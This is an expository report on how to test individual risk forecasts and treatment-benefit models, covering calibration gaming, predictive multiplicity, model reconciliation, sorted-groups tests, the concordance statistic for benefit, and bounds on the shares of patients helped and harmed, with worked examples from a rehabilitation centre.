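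In a simple version of the trick, the forecaster uses only round numbers, such as 60% and 70%, and keeps a tally for each one of how far the number of wet days is above or below what she forecast. Suppose it has rained too often on her 60% days and too seldom on her 70% days, by the same amount. She tosses a coin to choose between the two numbers. If it rains, a 70% forecast moves its tally towards zero, while a 60% forecast moves its tally away from zero by about as much. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. The changes therefore nearly cancel on average whatever the weather does, and they cancel more closely if she uses more closely spaced numbers. She can always find such a pair, or a number whose tally is already zero, because it can't rain too seldom on 0% days or too often on 100% days.

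Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that the problem goes beyond calibration. If a test of forecasts against outcomes is sure to pass a forecaster who knows the true chances, an algorithm that doesn't know them can also pass it, on any sequence of outcomes. The proof treats forecasting as a game against nature. Whatever chances nature sets, a forecast that states those chances passes the test. A standard theorem about such games then implies that a single randomized way of forecasting passes with high probability whatever nature does.

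This matters for a vendor that keeps recalibrating its model on the hospital's latest outcomes. Its calibration record could look excellent even if the model had learned nothing about the patients. (A model that the vendor froze before the test can't use the trick, which is a good reason to freeze it.)

Sandroni's result doesn't rule out tests that compare two forecasters. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, and separately Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, showed in 2008 that a test using both sets of forecasts can distinguish a forecaster who knows the true chances from one who doesn't. Feinberg and Stewart's test collects the days on which one forecaster gave, say, a 30% chance of rain and the other gave 60%. It can't have rained on both 30% and 60% of those days. The ignorant forecaster can make her forecasts match how often it rains overall, but she can't do so within categories that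 depend on forecasts she hasn't seen.

At the rehabilitation centre, the nurses' forecasts can serve this purpose and also act as a second baseline, provided that the nurses make them before seeing the model's. The most informative patients in the test are those on whom the nurses and the model differ. However, the comparison only shows that one side is wrong. Nobody can show that a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is wrong until somebody does better, and in the world where God fixed the wet days at random, nobody may ever do so.

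### Two accurate models, one patient

Outcome data don't determine the prediction for one person, so two models that fit the data well can give her very different predictions. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Machine learning researchers now call it predictive multiplicity.

Part of the disagreement comes from chance in the records. Suppose many developers each build the detailed model from a different sample of 200 patients, of whom 50 are older and had a complication. The true rate for these 50 is 80%, but the sample rates will typically be about 6 percentage points off, and 95% of them will fall between roughly 69% and 91%. If an insurer pays for longer stays only when the forecast is at least 75%, it would deny them to this whole group under nearly one in five of the developers'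 models. The models' overall squared error would average about 0.1785, compared with 0.175 for the true rates, so a test on a few hundred patients would be unlikely to distinguish the better models from the worse ones.

A tester can measure this instability without any new patients. She draws a random sample from the developer's records, with replacement, so that some patients appear more than once and others not at all. She then uses the developer's method to build a new model from the sample, and repeats both steps a few hundred times. If one patient's forecast ranges from 65% to 92% across these models, the vendor shouldn't quote it to the nearest percentage point. The exercise shows only how much the forecast depends on which patients happened to be in the records, so a forecast that hardly changes may still be a group average.

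Larger disagreements come from using different facts. Suppose vendor A sells the detailed model. Vendor B's model gives younger patients the same forecasts, but for older patients it uses whether they could stand unaided on admission instead of whether they had a complication. Half of the older patients with a complication could stand unaided, as could half of those without one. Of the older patients who couldn't, 80% still need care, compared with 40% of those who could. Both models are perfectly calibrated and have a squared error of 0.175.

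A's model gives an older patient who had a complication but can stand 80%, and B's gives her 40%. If the centre sends home everyone below 50%, she stays only if it bought A's model. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either model. Roth and colleagues ask how anyone can justify a serious decision based on one model when an equally good one would lead to the opposite decision.

### Reconciling two models

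They answer that the disagreement is useful evidence. It can't last if both sides accept the same data and are willing to change their models.

1. Find the people on whom the two models differ by more than a set amount, and stop if there are few of them.
2. Divide these people into those for whom A's forecast is higher and those for whom B's is higher.
3. In each set, compare each model's average forecast with the actual rate, and pick the largest error, giving more weight to larger sets.
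4. Shift that model's forecasts for that set by the size of the error, then start again.

At least one model must be wrong in each set. If the average forecasts are 40 points apart, the actual rate must be at least 20 points from one of them. Each shift that corrects a model lowers its squared error, so the process has to end, as it does for multicalibration.

Suppose the centre wants the two models to be within 15 points of each other for more than 90% of patients. Each row of the table stands for 125 older patients, and the younger patients don't matter because the models agree on them.

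| Older patients | Still need care | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complication, can't stand | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Complication, can stand | 70% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| No complication, can't stand | 70% | 40% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| No complication, can stand | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The models disagree in the two middle rows. Among patients who had a complication but can stand, B's forecast is 30 points too low, so it rises to 70%. Among those with no complication who can't stand, A's forecast is 30 points too low, so it also rises to 70%. The models are now at most 10 points apart, and the procedure stops. Both models' squared errors have fallen to about 0.164. The patient whose forecasts were 80% and 40% now has forecasts of 80% and 70%, and stays at the centre under either model.

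The bottom row shows why Roth and colleagues promise only that the models will agree, not that they will be right. Both models give these patients a 40% chance of needing care, but only 10% of them need it. The models' predictions for these patients matched from the start, so the procedure never tested them. In this example, an ordinary calibration check would now find the error, because since A's shift these are the only older patients to whom A gives 40%. In general, finding such an error takes a third model whose predictions differ from those of the first two, or an auditor who thinks to check the right group.

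Multiplicity persists in practice partly because developers limit themselves to one type of model, such as a decision tree of a certain depth. Several trees can then be equally good, with none better. The reconciled model can improve on the two models it combines because it doesn't have to be a tree.

All this assumes that the centre knows the actual rates. With a finite sample, the data must be new to both developers. The number of records needed grows with 1/(α³ε²), where ε is the allowed difference between the forecasts and 2α is the share of people on whom the models may still differ by more. Roth and colleagues call this remarkably small because it doesn't depend on how complicated the models are. But for forecasts within 5 points of each other for 90% of people, it is 3.2 million, before constants that make it larger. For forecasts within 1 point for 99% of people, it is in the tens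 of billions. These numbers guarantee agreement in the worst case, and ordinary models would probably agree with far fewer records. A centre that admits 1,000 patients can still sensibly use reconciliation to improve two models, but without a guarantee that they will agree.

Roth and colleagues also consider a man they call Kasey, who is among the 1% of people on whom the models still disagree. The models' agreement about everyone else does not help him, and Roth and colleagues admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. They can promise only that few people are in his position, so it is practical for an institution to treat those people differently. It could send their cases to a panel of experts, or use whichever forecast is more favourable to them.

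The more favourable forecast works well for a patient like Sullivan, who wanted to stay in the nursing home. It doesn't help a woman deciding about preventive surgery, like Angelina Jolie, because neither a high nor a low risk is simply in her favour. The 1% may also be spread unevenly. If a minority makes up 2% of the population, half of its members could be in Kasey's position without breaking the promise. A tester should therefore ask who the remaining people are as well as how many there are.

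People who think a model is wrong about them can also challenge it after it is in use. Roth and colleagues describe a "contestable" model, which comes with a reserved set of data that can be used to check a very large number of challenges. Anyone can name a group for which they think the forecasts are wrong. If the group is large enough and its average forecast is clearly off, the model's owner has to correct it. Patients with open wounds could win such a challenge as a group, but Sullivan couldn't win one alone because the owner may reject a group that is too small.

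### What buys back some verification

Each of the theorems depends on its conditions, and a tester who can change one of them gets something back.

The simplest change is to observe the same person many times. If a patient tries the stairs every morning for 100 days and manages on 60 of them, her own success rate is 60%, give or take 10 points, with no data needed from other patients. This works only for events that repeat, so it can't be used for the end of a nursing home stay or a first diagnosis of cancer. It also assumes that her days are alike, which is doubtful if she is recovering. If she was much stronger in the last month than in the first, 60% is an average over two different conditions, and the reference class problem returns as a question of which days to group together, rather than which people.

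A second option is to assume that similar people have similar chances. Other patients' outcomes then count as evidence about her, and more records narrow the range. Stronger assumptions allow firmer conclusions. Tibshirani and colleagues note that if the outcome follows a straight line with the same bell-shaped scatter everywhere, the textbook prediction interval for a straight-line model is valid for every individual combination of features. Liu and colleagues assume much less, mainly that the quantiles of the outcome, such as the median, can't change faster than a certain rate as the features change. They prove that a method that pools nearby cases then finds the right quantiles for individuals, and that no method can improve at a faster rate in the worst case.

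The number of records needed rises steeply with the number of features, because when there are many features even the nearest cases are far away. The table shows how many times more records it takes to halve the typical error. The last column uses a stronger assumption, which Barber also mentions, that the chances in addition have no sharp bends.

| Number of features | Chances change gradually | Chances change gradually, without sharp bends |
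|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 6 times |
| 5 | 128 times | 23 times |
| 10 | 4,096 times | 128 times |
| 20 | 4 million times | 4,096 times |

The tester may need less data if the features overlap so much that a few underlying facts determine most of them. Liu and colleagues also reduce the amount needed by first fitting an ordinary model and then studying only its errors, which usually vary less from person to person than the outcomes do. However, outcome data can't confirm the forecasts or the assumption that similar people have similar chances, so the tester has to take that assumption on trust. It also tends to fail in the cases that matter most. In Meehl's example, Professor X is almost the same as he was a day earlier, but he now has a fractured hip, and his chance of going to the cinema has fallen from 90% to nearly zero.

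Zhao and colleagues instead let the forecaster be random. Suppose a patient will in fact stay 17 days. A fixed forecaster's median for her is always too high or always too low. Their forecaster first draws a random number between 0 and 1, then tries to issue a forecast that puts her actual stay at that percentile. If it succeeds, her stay is below the median in half of its possible forecasts for her, and below the 90% mark in nine out of ten. This is individual calibration, and a tester can check it with one outcome per person by comparing the random number with the percentile where the outcome landed. With 1,000 patients, the tester can estimate the share of clear misses to within about 4 percentage points.

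But the guarantee now reflects the forecaster's random numbers more than the patient. A forecaster that ignores the file can pass by issuing extremely wide ranges and shifting them at random. Zhao and colleagues therefore also train their forecaster to keep its ranges narrow. In their experiment on predicting neighbourhood crime rates, versions that were better calibrated for the worst-off groups generally had wider ranges. The method works best when the features nearly determine the outcome, because noisy outcomes require much wider ranges.

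They also simulated a bank that used such forecasts to approve loans. When customers applied at random, the bank did worse than with an ordinary forecaster. When customers applied only if they expected the bank to misjudge them in their favour, it did better, because those customers could no longer rely on its mistakes.

A patient would probably find it strange that the same file could produce a median stay of 12 days on Monday and 25 on Tuesday, but averaging the two would remove the property that made the forecasts verifiable. Zhao and colleagues also left yes-or-no outcomes for future work, so their method doesn't cover the rehabilitation centre's question of whether a patient still needs care on day 14.

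## Testing a claim that some patients will benefit more than others

A model can accurately forecast what will happen to a patient without identifying what would help her. Suppose a vendor offers the rehabilitation centre a model that picks out the patients who should get an extra physiotherapy session every day. The model has to forecast how much the extra sessions would change each patient's outcome. Forecasting who will still need care on day 14 isn't enough, because the sessions would be wasted on a patient who would recover anyway or who is too ill to benefit.

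### Two outcomes for each patient

Statisticians describe this change with potential outcomes. Each patient has one outcome that would occur with the extra session and another that would occur without it, and the difference between them is her individual effect. She either gets the session or doesn't, so the centre sees only one of these outcomes. Nobody can therefore score a forecast of her individual effect against a recorded 0 or 1, as they can with a forecast of whether she will need care.

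Models estimate something else instead, the average effect among similar people, or conditional average treatment effect. In symbols it is

τ(*x*) = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X* = *x*],

where *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are the outcomes with and without treatment, *X* stands for the recorded facts, and E means the average. A randomized trial makes this quantity measurable. If chance alone decides who gets the session, treated and untreated patients with the same recorded facts are alike on average, so the difference between their outcome rates estimates τ(*x*).

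Suppose that 80% of older patients with a complication still need care without the session and 70% do with it. The average benefit is 10 percentage points. The session may have helped ten patients in every hundred and harmed none, or it may have helped as many as thirty and harmed twenty. The two rates rule out larger numbers of either.

The usual terms hide that researchers substitute a group average for the individual effect. *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (2025) puts "individual" in quotation marks when explaining this use of the conditional average. *Differentiated effect of hypothermia versus normothermia after cardiac arrest*, a study of cooling patients whose hearts had stopped, calls its estimates of the conditional average "individualized treatment effect" estimates throughout. When a vendor uses that phrase, a tester should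 assume it means a group average until the vendor shows otherwise.

### The sorted-groups test

Nobody can check one patient's predicted benefit, but a tester can check whether patients with high predicted benefits gain more, as a group, than patients with low ones. The standard procedure, from *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017), starts with the records of a randomized trial.

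1. Split the patients at random into two parts of about equal size.
2. Train the model on one part, then freeze it.
3. Use the frozen model to predict the benefit for each patient in the other part, and sort these patients into fifths by predicted benefit.
4. In each fifth, subtract the recovery rate of the untreated patients from that of the treated ones. This is the real effect for that fifth.
5. Regress the real effects on the predicted ones. A slope of 1 means that the predicted differences are the right size on average. A slope of 0 means either that patients don't differ in how much they benefit or that the model can't tell which ones do.
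6. Repeat everything with many new random splits and report the median result.

The last step is needed because a researcher who splits the data only once may unintentionally settle on a split that supports what she already believed. Taking medians lowers the guaranteed confidence level, so if the interval from each split has 95% confidence, Chernozhukov and colleagues guarantee only 90% for the median interval.

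The regression can also use individual patients, even though nobody can observe the treatment's effect on any one of them. In a trial that treats half the patients, the tester gives each treated patient who recovers a score of 2, each untreated patient who recovers a score of −2, and everyone else 0. If 60% of treated patients and 50% of untreated ones recover, the average score is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is the average effect. One patient's score is almost meaningless, but regressing thousands of scores on the predicted benefits gives the right slope on average. Chernozhukov and colleagues also include each patient's predicted outcome without treatment in the regression, which removes some of the noise.

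Suppose 2,000 patients from several rehabilitation centres are in the part of the trial that wasn't used to build the vendor's model. Each fifth has 400 patients, 200 with the extra session and 200 without. Benefit is the percentage-point rise in the chance of no longer needing care on day 14.

| Fifth, by predicted benefit | Average predicted benefit | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −5 | +4 |
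| Second | 0 | +7 |
| Middle | +5 | +3 |
| Fourth | +10 | +5 |
| Highest | +15 | +6 |

For recovery rates near 50%, the standard error of the effect in each fifth is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200), or 5 points. The effects in the highest and lowest fifths differ by 2 points, with a standard error of 5 × √2, or about 7 points. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about −12 to +16 points. It includes zero, so the ranking is unsupported, and it excludes the 20-point difference that the model predicted. The slope is 0.04, give or take 0.62, which rules out 1 but not 0.5.

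The session seems to work, with an average effect of 5 points across all 2,000 patients and a margin of error of about 4. A centre that followed the model would withhold the session from the fifth of patients with the lowest predicted effect. The model predicted that the session would harm these patients, but its measured effect on them was a 4-point benefit.

If the extreme fifths had really differed by 20 points, a test on 2,000 patients would have had about an 80% chance of detecting it. The same chance of detecting a real difference of 10 points would require nearly 8,000 patients, and 5 points would require more than 31,000. The tester needed only about 240 to show that the complication improved forecasts of who still needs care. These counts exclude the patients used to train the model. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) points out that keeping more patients for the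 test narrows the intervals but probably makes the model worse.

Analysts may be tempted to skip a test with so little power. *Heterogeneity in Treatment Effects of Reduced Versus Standard Dose of Cabazitaxel* reanalyses a trial of a prostate cancer drug. It uses this framework with 100 repetitions but reports no significance tests across its quarters, because a negative result would probably reflect low power. Low power is a fair reason not to conclude that all patients benefit equally, but it is no reason to trust the ranking.

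Chernozhukov and colleagues applied the procedure to a trial of small loans in Morocco, which covered 5,551 households in 162 villages. Half of the villages had gained access to a lender. With one of their two preferred methods, the slopes for borrowing, business output and profit were all about 0.25, so the predicted differences between households were roughly four times too large. The ranking was still informative. The average effect on yearly profit was about 1,600 dirhams, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the fifth of households with the highest predicted benefit gained about 10,700 dirhams and the fifth with the lowest lost about 1,200. The 90% interval for the gap ran from about 1,200 to 22,500. For household consumption, neither method found a reliable difference.

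### Scoring the whole ranking

Cutting patients into fifths is arbitrary, and a model might look better with quarters. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues, 2021) avoids this choice by scoring the ranking at every cut-off. For any top-ranked share of patients, such as the top 20%, the method subtracts the average treatment effect in all patients from the average effect in that share. The difference is how much a centre gains per treated patient by using the model to choose whom to treat. A rank-weighted average treatment effect is a weighted average of these gains over all possible shares.

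| Patients treated | Extra benefit if the predictions were right | Extra benefit measured |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 10 | 1 |
| Top 40% | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Top 60% | 5 | −0.3 |
| Top 80% | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the middle column averages 5 points and the last column about 0.3. A ranking unrelated to patients' individual effects would score zero in the long run. Equal weights count the patients at the very top of the ranking most heavily, which suits a treatment in short supply. The Qini coefficient, popular in marketing, weights each gain by the share treated, so it weights the top and bottom of the ranking symmetrically.

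The method uses only the order of the patients, so it can compare an effect model with a risk score, a written rule or a physiotherapist's own list. Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant sign of unequal benefit in two trials of intensive blood-pressure treatment, but clear evidence of it in a much larger advertising trial.

### Checking the size of the predicted benefits

A rank-weighted score depends only on the order of the predicted benefits, so it can't distinguish a model that predicts benefits between −5 and +15 points from one that predicts them between 4 and 6 in the same order. A centre deciding whether the session is worth its cost also needs the predicted sizes to be right. If the predictions are calibrated, then among patients with a predicted benefit of 10 points, treated patients do 10 points better on average than untreated ones.

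The natural baseline is to predict the average effect for every group. One measure, a version of R-squared, takes the average gap between the model's predicted effects and the measured effects across the groups, divides it by the same average gap for the baseline, and subtracts the result from 1. A perfect model scores 1. In the example above, the vendor's predictions are off by 6.4 points on average, more than five times the 1.2 points for a flat prediction of 5 points, so the score is −4.3.

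In *Prediction of Treatment Benefit With Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, Schefft, Stuke and colleagues (2026) did a more demanding check. They trained a model on 923 participants in two trials of an online therapy program, then applied it unchanged to three outside trials of similar programs. They measured benefit on a 27-point depression questionnaire and sorted the patients in each outside trial into quarters.

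| Outside trial | Participants | Slope (95% interval) | Top quarter minus bottom quarter, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moritz | 170 | 0.64 (−1.12 to 2.40) | 2.34 (−2.23 to 6.91) |
| Krämer | 364 | 1.45 (−0.47 to 3.38) | 4.37 (0.10 to 8.64) |
| Preiss | 132 | 1.04 (−0.99 to 3.07) | 1.19 (−2.51 to 4.89) |

A vendor could truthfully describe the slope of 1.04 as almost perfect calibration, but its interval includes negative slopes, which would mean the model ranks patients backwards. The results are mildly encouraging, since all three slopes are positive and the top quarter did better every time. The model relied mainly on how depressed people were at the start, and those with more severe depression benefited more.

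Even so, the ranking didn't help decide whom to treat. The quarter of patients with the lowest predicted benefit still improved by 1.2 to 8.5 points more with the therapy than without it. Schefft and colleagues calculated that withholding the therapy from that quarter would leave patients as a whole between 0.25 and 2 points worse off than treating everyone. To justify withholding a treatment, a model has to identify people whose benefit is too small to be worth the trouble, not just smaller than other people's.

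### The concordance statistic for benefit

Medical papers often report a single number, the concordance statistic for benefit. *Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect* explains how to compute it. The analyst matches each treated patient with a similar untreated one. A pair's observed benefit is +1 if only the treated patient did well, −1 if only the untreated one did, and 0 if both had the same outcome. The analyst then takes two pairs with different observed benefits and checks whether the model predicted more benefit for the pair that had more. The statistic is the share of these comparisons the model gets right, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

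The concordance-statistic for benefit looks like the AUC, the familiar measure for risk models, but it lacks some of the AUC's good properties. *Methodological concerns about “concordance-statistic for benefit” as a measure of discrimination* (Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of a breast cancer operation. Among women with low-grade tumours, it helps 74%, harms 25% and makes no difference to 1%, an average benefit of 49 percentage points. Among women with high-grade tumours, it helps 68%, harms 14% and makes no difference to 18%, an average of 54 points. The best possible model therefore predicts more benefit for the high-grade group. But if we pick one woman from each group, the low-grade woman has the better individual effect 23.8% of the time and the high-grade woman only 22.2%, with ties making up the rest. When the two groups are equally large, the best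 possible model scores 0.491, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The statistic also depends on how a patient's two potential outcomes are related, which an ordinary trial can't show. The score changes with the matching method too. Xia and colleagues usually got scores within 0.05 of each other whether they matched patients on recorded characteristics or on predicted benefit, but in some simulated populations the two scores differed by almost 0.25. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* argues that nobody has clearly defined what the statistic is meant to estimate.

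Xia and colleagues suggest measuring how widely a model's predicted benefits are spread. I doubt this helps a tester, because an overfitted model spreads its predictions widely. The vendor's model in the example predicted a 20-point spread, which the trial ruled out. A concordance of 0.55 or 0.6 on new patients is a reason to ask for the sorted groups with their intervals, which don't depend on matching.

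### When unequal benefit is only unequal risk

Suppose a drug cuts everyone's risk of stroke by a quarter. It lowers a 40% risk to 30%, a benefit of 10 percentage points, and a 4% risk to 3%, a benefit of 1 point. The higher-risk patient gets ten times the absolute benefit, even though the relative reduction is the same for both. Doctors call this risk magnification.

If the extra physiotherapy session also prevents a quarter of cases where a patient still needs care, the four groups at the rehabilitation centre benefit as follows.

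| Patients | Still need care without the session | With the session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, complication | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Older, no complication | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Younger, complication | 30% | 22.5% | 7.5 points |
| Younger, no complication | 10% | 7.5% | 2.5 points |

The detailed model from the start of this report puts the four groups in the right order of benefit, although its training data included no treated patients. It would pass the sorted-groups test in a large enough trial. Passing therefore doesn't show that a vendor's model has learned anything about how patients respond to treatment, and the tester should run a plain risk score through the same test as a baseline. Equal absolute benefits can also mean unequal relative ones. If the session took 5 points off everyone's risk, the relative reduction would be about 6% for patients at 80% risk and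 50% for patients at 10%.

Absolute benefit usually matters more for a decision, because the patient has to weigh it against side effects, cost and effort. Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020) also take this position in *The predictive approaches to treatment effect heterogeneity (PATH) statement*, the main guidance for trial analysts. The statement recommends looking for unequal benefit on both scales and distinguishes two kinds of analysis. Risk modelling predicts each patient's risk of the outcome, then measures the treatment's effect at different risk levels. Effect modelling predicts the benefit directly from many facts at once, as the vendor's model does. The statement recommends risk modelling whenever a trial shows an overall effect, and warns that effect modelling tends to find differences that aren't there.

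Risk magnification is common but not universal. Yadlowsky and colleagues note that some patients may be too sick for a treatment to help. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which implanted defibrillators for heart failure prolonged life mainly for patients in the middle of the risk range. In a trial of vitamin A for very premature babies, the half at lower risk of lung disease benefited strongly, while the quarter at highest risk apparently did not benefit at all. A centre that gives its extra sessions to the sickest patients is therefore assuming that they benefit most, which a trial can check.

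### The record of these models

Selby and colleagues reviewed 65 reports, published between 2020 and mid-2024, that used models to look for unequal benefit in 162 randomized trials.

| | Risk models | Effect models |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 31 | 41 |
| Claimed to find unequal benefit | 23 | 31 |
| Reviewers found the claim credible | 20 (87%) | 10 (32%) |

The comparison favours risk models partly because of how it was designed. The reviewers' criteria favour analyses that test few facts, have prior evidence and fix cut-offs in advance, and a risk score meets these criteria almost automatically. Two of the reviewers had also helped to produce the PATH guidance. But the effect models are still weak, because most of them searched through many facts (typically 17) with little reason to expect any particular one to matter. Only 10 of the 41 analyses checked their findings on outside data.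 Nine of those 10 counted as credible, though researchers may not publish models that fail such a check.

Effect models did best where one or two patient characteristics strongly changed the treatment's effect. In an analysis of steroids for pneumonia, which pooled six trials and tested its model on two more, benefit depended mostly on C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. Nearly half of the patients had levels so low that the model predicted no benefit. Of the seven reports that tried both kinds of model, this analysis was the only one in which effect modelling added something new.

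Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough failure so far in *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*. They tried 17 methods on two trials of aspirin after a stroke, with 19,435 and 21,106 patients. They trained each method on two-thirds of a trial's patients and tested it on the rest, then also trained on one trial and tested on the other. The table shows results from the first trial for four of the methods, using the larger set of facts. The last two columns use the R-squared measure described earlier, and a value below 0 means the method did worse than predicting the average effect for everyone.

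| Method | Concordance, training | Concordance, new patients | R-squared, training | R-squared, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random forests for treated and untreated | 0.972 | 0.491 | 0.245 | −5.855 |
| Separate logistic regressions | 0.541 | 0.502 | 0.685 | −1.701 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 | 0.083 | 0.053 |
| Bayesian trees (X-learner) | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.430 | 0.426 |

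In the training data, the random forests seemed to identify almost perfectly who benefits, but they did no better than chance on new patients from the same trial. A vendor who reported only the training results could therefore claim near-perfect accuracy. The Bayesian trees' R-squared held up on new patients, but their concordance was barely above chance, and with 17 methods tested, one decent result may be luck. Even simple methods predicted patients' outcomes well, so predicting outcomes accurately was no sign that a method could predict who benefits.

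Chen and colleagues conclude that the methods aren't reliable enough to guide treatment for individual patients. Their evidence supports that, but it doesn't establish whether the methods missed real differences between patients or there were none to find. Aspirin prevented death or dependency in only about 13 patients per 1,000. With roughly 6,500 test patients from the first trial, the standard error in each fifth is nearly 3 points, so differences of a point or two couldn't be detected. In simulations where patients did differ, logistic regression recovered the benefits if its assumptions were correct, while the causal forest did poorly.

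### Models that disagree about the same patient

Selby and colleagues found two reports that reached opposite conclusions from the same trial of dabigatran and warfarin, drugs that prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. In one, three facts about the patients seemed to change which drug was better. In the other, researchers tried four machine learning methods on the same data and found no such differences. In another report, the findings changed when the researchers altered only the random number that starts the algorithm.

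Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, treat such conflicts as the reference class problem in another form, since each model in effect compares the patient with a different set of similar people. They cite a study that applied three established heart-disease risk scores to a representative sample of the population. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the advice depended on which score the doctor used. (These scores predict risk, so the disagreement is about who is at high risk and only indirectly about whom aspirin helps.)

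They propose applying the reconciliation procedure for risk models to predicted benefits, with the measured effect in place of the actual rate. This requires more data than reconciling risks. An effect is the difference between two rates, each measured in half of the patients, so its standard error is twice that of a single rate for the whole group, and reaching the same precision requires four times as many patients.

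Suppose model A predicts a 15-point benefit for 400 patients, model B predicts 5 points, and the trial measures 6. The margin of error is about 10 points, so the data are compatible with both predictions, and correcting A could just be fitting it to noise. With 1,600 such patients and the same result, the margin is about 5 points, which rules out A's prediction. Chang and colleagues hope that reconciliation will spare doctors from choosing between models. In principle it does, but few trials include enough patients on whom two models disagree.

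### Records without randomization

Most of a hospital's existing data come from ordinary care, where doctors and families decide who gets which treatment. Treated and untreated patients may therefore differ in ways that affect recovery, which statisticians call confounding. If they do, the difference in their outcomes does not measure the treatment's effect.

Among the older rehabilitation patients with a complication, 95% of those without family help still need care, compared with 65% of those with it. Suppose the extra session does nothing, but families ask for it, so 80% of the patients who get it have family help, compared with 20% of those who don't. Then 71% of the treated patients and 89% of the untreated ones still need care, so the session seems to reduce the need for care by 18 percentage points. If family help makes no difference to younger patients, the session will seem to do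 nothing for them, and a model trained on these records will predict that older patients with a complication benefit most.

Testing the model on new patients from the same centre won't expose the mistake, because families will still ask for the session and the 18 points will appear again. The sorted-groups test would give a steady ranking and a slope near 1. If the centre had recorded family help, an analyst could compare patients who had the same level of it, and the effect would vanish. Other unrecorded factors could still confound the comparison, and Chen and colleagues warn that splitting patients into subgroups makes such confounding worse.

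Results from one hospital's ordinary records may also not hold in another's. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* used such records to compare ways of raising the dose of drugs that support blood pressure. The overall difference in risk between two strategies was −9.66 points in one database and +0.73 in a second. The second database's estimates were all very imprecise, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Differences in which patients got which strategy may explain the rest.

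## Measuring one patient's own response to a treatment

A randomized trial can measure an average effect almost exactly, but the same average can come from very different numbers of patients helped and harmed. Suppose 60% of patients recover with a treatment and 50% recover without it. The treatment may have helped 10% of patients and harmed none, or helped 50% and harmed 40%.

### The share of patients helped or harmed

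Since each patient has two potential outcomes, there are four kinds of patient. Some recover either way, some recover in neither case, some recover only with the treatment (it helps them) and some recover only without it (it harms them). The 60% who recover with the treatment are those who recover either way plus those it helps, and the 50% who recover without it are those who recover either way plus those it harms. The share helped is therefore 10 percentage points larger than the share harmed.

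The share harmed can't be below zero, so the treatment helps at least 10%. It can help only the 50% who would not recover without it. The share helped is therefore between 10% and 50%, and the share harmed is between 0% and 40%.

| Out of 100 patients | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 50 | 10 |
| Recover only with the treatment | 10 | 50 |
| Recover only without it | 0 | 40 |
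| Recover in neither case | 40 | 0 |
| Total recovering if everyone gets it | 60 | 60 |
| Total recovering if nobody gets it | 50 | 50 |

A larger trial can't tell the two columns apart, because the totals are the same in both.

*Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* (Fan and Park, 2010) works out such limits for outcomes on a scale, such as days in a rehabilitation centre. Suppose 70% of treated patients are home by day 20, compared with 40% of untreated ones. Then at least 30% of patients are home by that day only because of the treatment. The tester looks for the day when the treated patients are furthest ahead, because it gives the highest minimum.

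Their formula assumes outcomes that vary continuously. Applied directly to the 60% and 50%, it would give an upper limit of 100% on the share of patients the treatment helped. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) gives a corrected version that brings the limit back to 50%. The ranges can be very wide in practice. In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), a field experiment on how people repay pawnshop loans, between 28% and 96% of borrowers gained.

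### Narrowing the range

Recorded facts about patients can narrow the range. Suppose the 60% and 50% recovery rates are averages over two groups of equal size. In the first group, 90% recover with the treatment and 60% without it, so it helps between 30% and 40% of them. In the second, 30% recover with it and 40% without it, so it helps between 0% and 30%. Across both groups, it helps between 15% and 35%.

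An assumption can narrow it further. If the treatment never harms anyone, the share helped equals the average effect, which is 10%.

*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) combines trial data with data on what people choose for themselves. In its invented trial, 49% of men with a deadly disease survive with a drug and 21% survive without it. The trial alone implies that the drug saves between 28% and 49% of men and kills between 0% and 21%. A survey then finds that 70% of men choose the drug, and that 70% survive both among those who take it and among those who don't.

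The men who chose the drug and survived are 70% of 70%, or 49% of all men. Only 49% survive when everyone gets the drug, so the men who avoided it would all have died on it. But 70% of those men survived without it, and these survivors make up 21% of all men. The drug would therefore have killed 21% of men, which means that it saves 49%. Women have almost the same trial results but different survey results, and the same reasoning shows that the drug saves 28% of them and kills none.

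Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". The approach requires the people in the trial and the survey to be alike, including in what they would choose. Even in two halves of one arthritis trial, with nearly identical procedures, patients taking the same drug had different results. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that taking part in a study can change how patients respond.

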